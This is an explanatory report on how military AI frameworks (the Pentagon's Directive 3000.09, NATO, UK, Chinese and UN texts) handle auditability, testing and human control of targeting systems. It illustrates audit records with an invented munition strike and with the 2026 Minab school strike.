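# Auditability, Human Control and Testability in Military AI Frameworks

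## What military AI frameworks govern and the terms they rely on

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search for targets, recommend them to officers and, in some weapons, attack them directly. Since 2012 governments, alliances and UN bodies have issued documents that set requirements for these uses. These documents, known as frameworks, include laws, internal orders and statements of intent. They share much the same requirements. Reviewers should be able to establish how engineers built a system and what it did (auditability). Tests should measure the system's behaviour well enough to support a decision to field it (testability). People should control the use of force and be able to stop or correct a system that goes wrong.

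The frameworks deal with two kinds of technology. One is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without a person carrying out those steps. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives the best-known official definition, which covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The other main definition comes from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses "identify, select, and engage". The U.S. glossary already treats target selection as a form of identification, so the extra verb matters less than it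 seems to.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. It might combine drone video with intercepted radio traffic and present an officer with a ranked list of buildings. The same image-recognition model could run in a decision-support system, where a person decides whether to attack after seeing its output, or in an autonomous weapon, which can attack without that decision.

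That difference strongly affects which rules apply. The American directive covers only weapon systems, and the Geneva definition covers only systems that engage targets. A program that proposes hundreds of targets a day to a human officer can therefore fall outside both, even though its errors may kill as many people as a faulty weapon would. The directive also excludes mines, which explode without anyone's further approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of the American categories in a law and security journal, identifies a newer problem of the same kind. It is unclear where the Pentagon's scheme places AI agents that plan multi-step actions and propose them to commanders, an approach the company Scale AI promotes as "agentic warfare".

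### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the "kill chain". Armed forces divide it differently, but five steps are enough to show where software is used: find, identify, decide, engage and assess.

Finding means noticing that something is there. Software searches radar returns, video and radio signals for anything that deserves a closer look, usually because there is far more data than analysts could watch. Identifying means establishing what the thing is. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, assigns a label such as "air-defence radar" and often a score for how well the signal fits that label.

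Deciding means choosing to attack a particular object at a particular time with a particular weapon. A decision-support system may rank possible targets, suggest a munition or estimate the harm to nearby civilians, but it leaves that choice to an officer. An autonomous weapon system checks whether an object meets conditions that people set earlier and, if it does, attacks without an officer deciding on that particular object.

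Engaging covers the weapon's release, timing and final approach. Homing missiles have automated part of this step for decades by steering themselves. Assessing comes afterwards and determines whether the strike hit, what else it damaged and whether a second one is necessary. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after aiming and firing.

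The U.S. Department of Defense classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The weapon remains semi-autonomous even if selecting targets is the only step the operator performs. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, came close to this pattern. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by onboard vision and detonate on impact.

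The boundary of the category depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. It is at least arguable that the operator's original choice no longer covers those attacks.

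### An invented case: the radar-hunting munition

In a hypothetical case, a crew launches a munition that circles over an area of 10 km by 10 km at 50 metres per second, searches for air-defence radars and attacks one without further approval. The figures are invented, but weapons of this type exist. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

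At 180 km/h, the munition crosses the 100-square-kilometre area in 200 seconds. The people involved have chosen the area and a type of target, but not a specific radar. Under the American definitions, the munition is therefore an autonomous weapon system, because a type of target is not a specific target group. Its onboard systems find, identify and engage the radar. People made their part of the decision before launch, when nobody could know which radar the munition would find or what would be next to it.

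### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms, which describe a person's position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", no one is in a position to approve or veto the attack. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" to what it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

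These are not official American terms. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomous weapons, require a human in the loop, or use the phrase "human in the loop."

The same weapon can have a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on how it is configured. If a radar-hunting munition has no radio link after launch, the crew is out of the loop. If it has a link and an abort button, the crew is on the loop. If it must wait for the crew's confirmation, the crew is in the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but in 2023 its chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security takes this as a sign that autonomy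 depends on the choice to let a machine act as well as on its technical capacity. An inspector could not tell which label applied from the hardware alone. Analysts still disagree about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 UN report linked to attacks in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Its manufacturer disputes that it was fully autonomous.

More seriously, the labels record a person's position but not what the person can do there. An operator who has four seconds to approve a coloured box on a screen, with no way to check what is inside it, is in the loop. A crew that launches the munition with a ten-minute limit and no radio link is out of the loop, even if it has spent two days confirming that the 100 square kilometres contain enemy radars and no civilians. Yet that crew has probably exercised more control over who gets hurt than the operator has. Time, information, understanding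 of the system and the authority to refuse all affect the quality of control, and the labels measure none of them.

### The legal duties and the weapons review

Military AI systems must meet the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which predates the technology. Three IHL duties come up often in this field, and much of their modern wording comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

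Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

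The three principles are not equally easy to apply to the radar-hunting munition. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective and its signal may identify it, so distinction looks manageable if the classifier does not confuse it with a civilian emitter such as an airport radar. Proportionality is harder because it depends on what surrounds the radar at the moment of the strike, and a mobile radar can park beside a block of flats after the launch. The duty to cancel depends on someone being able to learn of the change and act on it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva group, has described a disagreement over whether existing law leaves an accountability gap here. IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. If the munition cannot make a legal judgement, its users must make one before launch that holds for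 the whole area and the whole flight.

A weapons review comes long before an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body approves the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. A favourable review does not make later attacks lawful, since a soldier can still commit a crime with a rifle that easily passed review.

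### Why learned models are harder to inspect

The lawyer and the test engineer both need to know how the weapon's software will behave, which depends partly on how engineers built it. If they wrote its recognition rules by hand, they might have specified a frequency band, a pulse length and a rotation rate for each type of radar. An inspector can read those thresholds, dispute them, and test signals just on either side of them.

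A learned model has no such list. Its makers collect labelled examples, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, often millions, until the model's outputs fit the labels. An inspector can read every number, but no single one stands for "air-defence radar", so the inspector mostly has to infer the model's behaviour from its outputs on test cases. If every training photograph of a radar showed desert, the model may be responding partly to sand, and reading the numbers would not reveal this. Researchers can trace what some parts of some models do, but that is still far from a readable set of rules. The difference is one of degree, since a large hand-written program can also be too complex for its readers to understand.

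### What legal force the frameworks have

Frameworks that use almost the same words can differ completely in what happens when someone ignores them.

| Type | Example | Who undertakes to follow it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty law | Additional Protocol I (1977) | States that have joined | Binding in international law |
| National directive | DoD Directive 3000.09 | The department that issues it | Binding inside that department; the government can change it |
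| Alliance principles | NATO's principles of responsible use of AI (2021) | Member states | Political commitment |
| Political declaration | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) | States that choose to endorse it | Political commitment |
| UN consensus text | GGE report of September 2026 | CCW parties, which agree the wording | None by itself; it can feed into a later treaty |

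The treaty law at the top of the table binds most states but does not mention AI. Governments can revise or decline to sign most of the documents that cover software, testing and operator interfaces.

The American directive binds the military departments, but Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. A directive can also change quickly. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear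 to have published a new version since.

Consensus texts have a different weakness. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, so the texts keep only wording that no party opposed strongly enough to block. States may also record their own interpretation when they agree to a text. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

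The main dates are these:

- **November 2012:** The Pentagon issues the original Directive 3000.09.
- **2013:** CCW parties agree to start discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings begin in 2014.
- **December 2016:** The CCW's Fifth Review Conference sets up the GGE.
- **2019:** The GGE agrees on guiding principles.
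- **February 2020:** The Pentagon adopts its AI Ethical Principles.
- **October 2021:** NATO adopts its principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy.
- **June 2022:** The UK Ministry of Defence publishes its policy on AI in defence.
- **January 2023:** The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09.
- **February 2023:** The Netherlands hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States presents the Political Declaration.
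- **2024:** The GGE begins a three-year mandate and works from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises between sessions.
- **5 June 2026:** The White House orders the update of Directive 3000.09.
- **4 September 2026:** The GGE adopts its final report by consensus, as its chair told a later United Nations meeting.
- **21 November 2026:** The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ends with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

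## How the main frameworks word the requirements, and where they agree

Most of the documents on that timeline are short. The Pentagon's five AI Ethical Principles of 2020 fit on a page, and the GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019 take up little more. People who apply them work from single phrases, so the exact wording matters more than in a long technical standard.

Some less familiar texts are also relevant. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal rulebook that turns its 2022 policy into instructions for project teams. India's armed forces launched their Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework, a guide for developers and evaluators, in October 2024. China set out its position in a general paper on military AI in December 2021 and a July 2022 paper on which autonomous weapons it regards as "unacceptable". Each REAIM summit has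 also produced a document: a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, and a list of 20 principles in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

Words in quotation marks below come from the texts themselves, and the rest is summary.

| Framework | Audit | Testing | Human control | Correction | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US five principles (2020) | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | "testing and assurance within those defined uses" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | Internal policy | Not withdrawn |
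| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Applies the five principles to AI in weapons | Realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | System ends the attack or consults the operator if it cannot keep within set limits | Binding inside the department | In force; no revision published |
| NATO principles (2021) and strategy (2024) | "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" | Testing within defined use cases, plus certification | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility | "disengagement or deactivation" | Political commitment | Kept in the 2024 strategy |
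| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | No separate principle | Ministry policy and internal rules | In force |
| Political Declaration (2023) | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | "appropriate and rigorous testing" | "appropriate care" | "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" | Political commitment | 58 endorsements by late 2024 |
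| REAIM documents (2023, 2024, 2026) | Staff can understand and trace outputs (2024) | Testing in general terms | "human judgment and control over the use of force" (2024) | Safeguards against malfunction (2024) | Political commitment | 35 of 85 states present backed the 2026 text |
| GGE guiding principles (2019) | None | Risk assessment during design and testing | Human responsibility for decisions on using weapons | None | Consensus text, not binding | Not withdrawn |
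| China's papers (2021, 2022) | No audit clause | Safety and reliability in general terms | Acceptable weapons stay under human control | People can suspend the weapon at any time | National position | No treaty has adopted it |
| India's framework (2024) | Transparency | Reliability and robustness; the framework's main subject | No separate principle | No separate principle | Guidance for the armed forces | Launched October 2024 |

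### How the wording spread

The American, NATO and Political Declaration rows are similar because all three draw on the same proposal. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted all five headings and edited the text under them. NATO's list came next, and the U.S. State Department then used most of the same clauses in the Political Declaration.

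Shared phrases show that NATO's text and the Declaration derive from the American one. The American text, as reproduced in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), limits AI to "explicit, well-defined uses". NATO's has "explicit, well-defined use cases", and the Declaration returns to "uses". All three provide for avoiding "unintended consequences" and for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO also kept "appropriate levels of judgment and care" verbatim. Documents this short do not match so closely by accident, and the United States was involved in all of them. Nearly 60 states have accepted this wording, but it began in one department and few of them developed it themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than the number of signatures suggests.

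Another phrase that spread from Geneva is "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which the GGE agreed on in 2019. The Seoul blueprint of 2024 has almost the same sentence, with "responsibility" added. China, Russia and the United States all joined the 2019 consensus, and this is probably the most widely shared idea in the field.

Britain and India wrote their principles more independently. The British policy puts "human-centricity" first and explicitly mentions human control, which the five American principles and NATO's list do not. India's five headings (reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, privacy) resemble the lists that civilian regulators use. Privacy is not a heading in the American, NATO or British principles.

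The Pentagon's changes to the board's wording are at least as informative as what it copied. The board's version, quoted in ANSI's *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles Recommendations* (2019), made people responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The Pentagon's version, which the Department of Defense reaffirmed in a 2021 memorandum, covers only "development, deployment, and use". The board had also provided for "human or automated" deactivation of a misbehaving system. The Pentagon dropped those words, so its principle does not specify whether a person or a program should deactivate the system.

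The requirement for human judgement weakened more than the others from one framework to the next. Since 2012 the Pentagon's weapons directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2020 principles cover all military AI, from logistics to targeting, and apply judgement to the development, deployment and use of the technology. NATO's wording is equally broad and does not mention force. The Political Declaration that the United States launched in February 2023 included appropriate levels of human judgement, but the version that states endorsed that November refers only to "appropriate care". The clauses on testing and deactivation changed little in the same negotiations, which suggests that governments found them easier to accept.

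### Auditable by whom, and tested against what

The texts in the table that provide for an audit leave it to the institutions that own the system. The Defense Innovation Board wrote of "technical experts" who would understand how a system works. The Pentagon changed this to "relevant personnel", which could mean an engineer, a lawyer or a programme manager. The Political Declaration narrows it to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". NATO allows review at alliance level as well as national level, so an ally might in principle be able to review another member's system. None of these clauses gives a parliament, a court or the Red Cross any access.

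They also concern how engineers built the system more than what it later did. "Methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" would give a reviewer of the radar-hunting munition its training data, design history and test reports. Explaining why the munition dived on one emitter and passed over another would also take a record from the flight. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the defence bill the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require systems to keep such records, covering "target selection data and logic", and the Pentagon to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

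The frameworks share a requirement to test systems "within those defined uses", which is sensible because nobody can test a system for everything. But whoever defines the use also decides what the tests must cover. If the munition's makers define its use as detecting air-defence radars in open desert, they can meet the principle with desert tests, and a commander who launches it over a port is using it in conditions the tests didn't cover. Directive 3000.09 is tougher because it requires testers to assume that an adversary will adapt, for instance by switching a radar off or planting a decoy transmitter. NATO adds certification procedures, and its 2024 strategy includes a plan for testing arrangements across the alliance. The British requirement that systems be "demonstrably reliable" usefully puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't specify how much proof is enough. None of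 the American, NATO or British principles gives an acceptable error rate.

The frameworks' wording on correction leaves a less obvious gap. The American and NATO principles and the Declaration provide for deactivating a system when it shows "unintended behavior". A munition that dives on the right kind of radar beside a block of flats is behaving as intended, yet the IHL duty to cancel the attack may still apply. A force could satisfy the deactivation clause with a good fault detector and still have no way to cancel such an attack.

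Directive 3000.09 partly addresses the problem. Senator Gallego described its procedures as ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination", in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Limits on time and area can work without a radio link, since the munition can destroy itself after ten minutes. Such limits stop the munition from wandering but do nothing about the flats. China's formula requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which would cover that case if someone is watching.

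### Control by which person, at which step

The human control column has the least agreement and the most varied terms: judgement, care, responsibility, oversight, involvement and control. These terms differ in meaning. A commander can be held responsible after an event without having had any practical way of changing it. Oversight requires somebody to watch, and control requires that the person's actions affect the result. The frameworks agree most on responsibility, which requires the least from a designer.

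The British Ministry of Defence uses several of these terms. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares the British texts with American and NATO ones. It quotes "appropriate human oversight" from JSP 936, and "meaningful human control" together with "context-appropriate human involvement" from the wider 2022 policy. Under that policy, such involvement could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance. A project team could therefore meet this requirement by having an operator watch a screen or by setting a well-chosen map boundary.

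Applied to the radar-hunting munition without a radio link, the texts give different answers:

- **Directive 3000.09** names "commanders and operators" but no step at which they must exercise judgement. A careful decision before launch could be enough.
- **The British policy** could also accept the munition, if the limits on area, time and target type are tight enough to count as control.
- **NATO's principles** require judgement, care and clear responsibility, and they leave each ally to decide what this means for a particular weapon.
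- **China's 2022 paper** puts the munition in neither of its categories. It is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it in flight. It is not unacceptable either, because that label requires five features together: lethality, no human control throughout the task, no way to terminate it, indiscriminate killing, and learning that takes the weapon beyond what people expected.

China's definition of "unacceptable" systems is so narrow that it is hard to name a weapon that meets it. A military would have little use for a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop. China can therefore support a ban on such systems that would barely restrict its own programmes. Its description of acceptable weapons is a stricter test than the American one, at least as written, but the paper does not propose to prohibit everything that fails it.

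The meaning of control also depends on which systems a framework covers. The five principles, NATO's list and the Political Declaration apply to any military AI, including software that recommends targets to an officer. Directive 3000.09, which has the most demanding language on testing and judgement, covers only weapons. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's definition should extend to the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones, since the decision to strike is increasingly made there. They propose that it cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a real gap, but a program that passes each target to an officer for approval would still fall outside the definition, however little time the officer had.

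A House bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording depends on the software's influence, so it fits decision-support systems much better than wording that depends on whether a person formally approves.

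### Russia and others who reject a common standard

In its papers to the Geneva group, Russia treats human control as an important limit on autonomy. It also argues that existing IHL is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of control, which need not include direct control by an operator. Under this approach, an outside inspector would have no standard to check against.

Russia also objects to the forum. In 2023 it voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Its representative said that the text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW (United Nations, 2023). The argument has some merit, because rival forums can split experts and diplomats between them. It also suits Russia, which can block decisions in the CCW but not in the Assembly. India also voted against the resolution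 and has opposed a new treaty, although its armed forces now have an evaluation framework.

The United States rejects a fixed level of control for a different reason. It told the Geneva group in 2018 that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the environment and the function. This is a fair point, since a missile-defence gun on a ship may have seconds to react and nothing but sea around it, and a rule suited to a drone over a city would make it unusable. But a standard that varies with circumstances can still list them. The American wording does not, so a critic has no way to show that a particular level was inappropriate.

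The United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against its successor in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the 2025 text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The resolution did little more than arrange a three-day meeting and encourage states to address the subject. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had opposed it in committee.

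Two related votes that autumn show how much depends on the text:

- **Nuclear command systems.** The Assembly called for human "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations record lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine. Yet Britain, France and the United States had jointly committed themselves in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. A vote against a resolution is therefore poor evidence that a state opposes human control as such.
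- **Autonomous weapons.** The First Committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text that called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign group behind that page wants a treaty, but the resolution only looks ahead to future negotiations.

Discussion in the Assembly has widened beyond weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin), a survey of 2025, notes that the UN secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain that year and that talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York. At the meeting arranged by resolution 80/58, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, states and non-governmental organisations exchanged views on the wider military uses of AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the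 Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The resolution gave the meeting no power to set rules, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to send a factual summary to the First Committee's autumn session. The CCW separately continued work on its own text on weapons.

The REAIM summits have lost support over the same period. China and the United States both backed the 2023 Call to Action. About 60 states endorsed the 2024 blueprint, but China did not. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 states present in 2026 signed, and that China and the United States did not. The more specific documents have attracted fewer signatures, but American policy had also changed by 2026, so the wording cannot explain all of the decline.

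### What binds anyone, and what Washington has left in force

The only binding texts in the table are those that defence ministries wrote for their own staff, and no foreign government or victim can enforce them. IHL binds states regardless of these texts, which is why several governments say they need nothing more.

This makes what the Pentagon does with its own rules very important, and it has changed much of the organization and policy around them since 2025. In August 2025 it moved its chief AI office under the research and engineering branch. The office's head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang,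 the order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

Sources disagree on whether that order also abolished the requirement for human judgement, but the better evidence is that the requirement survived. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), wrote in March that the January memo had "apparently removed" it. However, a Congressional Research Service (2026) primer issued later that month gives January 2023 as the directive's most recent update, and Liang, writing in the summer, treats the requirement as established policy. Human Rights Watch has a stronger case on the memo's priorities, because an instruction to adopt AI as fast as possible can weaken a requirement in practice without changing its wording.

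The Pentagon's account of the directive is also unreliable. In June 2026 an official told reporters that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require a human in the loop. The official may have been describing current practice, or a policy the department wants the public to believe it has. Either way, the department can change its practice without amending the directive.

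The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 changed the vocabulary more than any earlier step. The White House ordered the update of the directive and rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. That guidance had listed prohibited uses and set minimum risk practices for the most consequential uses. The new memorandum requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It still provides for testing, giving officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also still provides for correction, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. This definition is broader than the 2020 principle in one respect, because it is not limited to cases of unintended behaviour.

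The memorandum does not use the words "auditable" or "human judgment". It relies instead on the chain of command, and holds commanders and heads of agencies responsible for protecting civil liberties and privacy. The 2020 principles did not specify who could shut a system off. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's approval.

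The five principles remain in place, but the Pentagon has few people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, adds that the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts in February and that its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Those last gaps began before most of the policy changes, so hostility to the principles cannot explain all of them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports from the same audit that officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely.

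The Senate committee's bill would turn part of this policy into law by making "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement. NOTUS points out that the text does not describe what that judgment would look like, whereas Liang reads the bill as an attempt to elaborate on it. Both are partly right, because the bill lists things a person would need, such as monitoring data, a means of intervention and a fail-safe for manual control, but does not specify how much thought that person must give to an attack. In the summer of 2026, the bill's passage through both chambers was still uncertain, and the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

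A U.S. Senate bill defines the Pentagon's principles as the text "in effect on January 1, 2025", which is a small safeguard against edits like those made in 2020. If that definition became law, the Pentagon could still rewrite its principles, but the statute would keep referring to the earlier text.

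## Auditability: what is recorded and what a record can show

An investigator who has to account for one particular strike needs more than the design documents that most frameworks' audit clauses cover. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition of traceability that fits the task: the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. For a weapon, that takes four layers of records:

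- **Development records** cover where the training data came from, who labelled it, what the engineers chose and how the system performed in tests.
- **Configuration records** identify the software, model version and settings that somebody loaded onto this weapon on this day.
- **Operating logs** hold sensor inputs, model outputs, confidence scores and operator actions, with the time of each.
- **Command records** contain the orders, the legal advice and the limits on target, area and time.

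The manufacturer, the maintenance crew, the weapon and a headquarters each hold part of the record. An investigator can join these parts only if they use the same serial numbers, version numbers and clock. If the weapon flew with model 4.2 and the test file covers model 4.1, the investigator cannot connect the flight to a test of the model that flew.

Decision-support systems need the same layers. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) points out that such systems often combine neural networks with hand-written rules, so a user has to be able to follow each component and how the components work together.

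Most software writes logs, but engineers design them for finding bugs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such logs from audit, which produces evidence for someone who will judge what happened, perhaps years later. Audit records need a fixed structure, must be complete and tamper-evident, and should still be usable when the investigator has only part of the system's state. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, and it is especially important for a weapon that destroys itself.

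Engineers usually make a log tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash function turns any file into a short digest, and changing one character of the file changes the digest. The recorder computes each digest from the new entry and the previous digest: h(n) = H(entry(n), h(n−1)). If somebody alters entry 40, every digest from the 40th onwards stops matching. A person who controls the whole recorder could recompute the chain, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest digest. An intact chain doesn't prove that the sensor readings in the log were correct.

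### One mistaken strike

Suppose a crew launches the radar-hunting munition at 14:00 with a ten-minute limit. Six minutes later it dives on a weather radar at a small civilian airfield and kills two technicians. The details are invented, and for the moment the munition's log survives. The investigator would need these entries:

| Layer | Entries |
|---|---|
| Development | Radar types in the training data and their labels; how often weather radars fooled the classifier in tests; why engineers set the attack threshold at 0.85 |
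| Configuration | Serial number; model version and its digest; permitted radar types, map boundary, threshold and time limit as loaded |
| Operating | Position and time; the received signal; the score of 0.91 for "air-defence radar" and the scores for other labels; sensor faults; the moment the munition committed to the dive |
| Command | The launch order; intelligence on the area; the list of protected sites that staff checked; legal advice; the officer who set the limits |

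The full record might show that the munition stayed inside its boundary, carried the right software and scored the signal above the threshold. It might also show that the training data included weather radars but none of this make, and that the test report mentioned the omission on page 60. The planning staff knew about the airfield but had never seen the test report. Someone who checked only one layer could have found everything in order, because the mistake was the engineers' failure to tell the planners about the gap in the training data.

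Without the development records, the investigator would know that the classifier confused two radars, but not whether anyone could have foreseen the error. The investigator also could not tell whether it was an isolated failure or a defect in every munition of that type.

Without the configuration records, nobody can be sure which model and threshold were used on the flight. The crew may have loaded last month's version, or a threshold of 0.65 left over from an exercise.

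Losing the operating log makes it hardest to establish what happened. The investigator then has only a crater and some launch paperwork, which fit several explanations. The classifier may have failed, jamming may have pushed the munition off course, or an enemy radar may have been transmitting from beside the runway.

When only the command records are missing, the investigator can explain everything the munition did but not the decision to launch it. Whether the planners met IHL's duty of precautions depends on what they knew about the airfield and what they could feasibly have checked.

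### What the Minab records left open

One strike shows how gaps can arise between the layers. On 28 February 2026, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg investigation that found military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, recommended the site for attack, among others.

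凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that an American analyst had noticed the change of use by 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. It also says that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. But three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry repeated warnings to re-verify old data, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

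Both accounts may be true, of different programs or different staff. An operating log of which warnings appeared on which screen, and who dismissed them, would settle the matter. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison of old and new satellite images. A command record would show whether anyone made that request.

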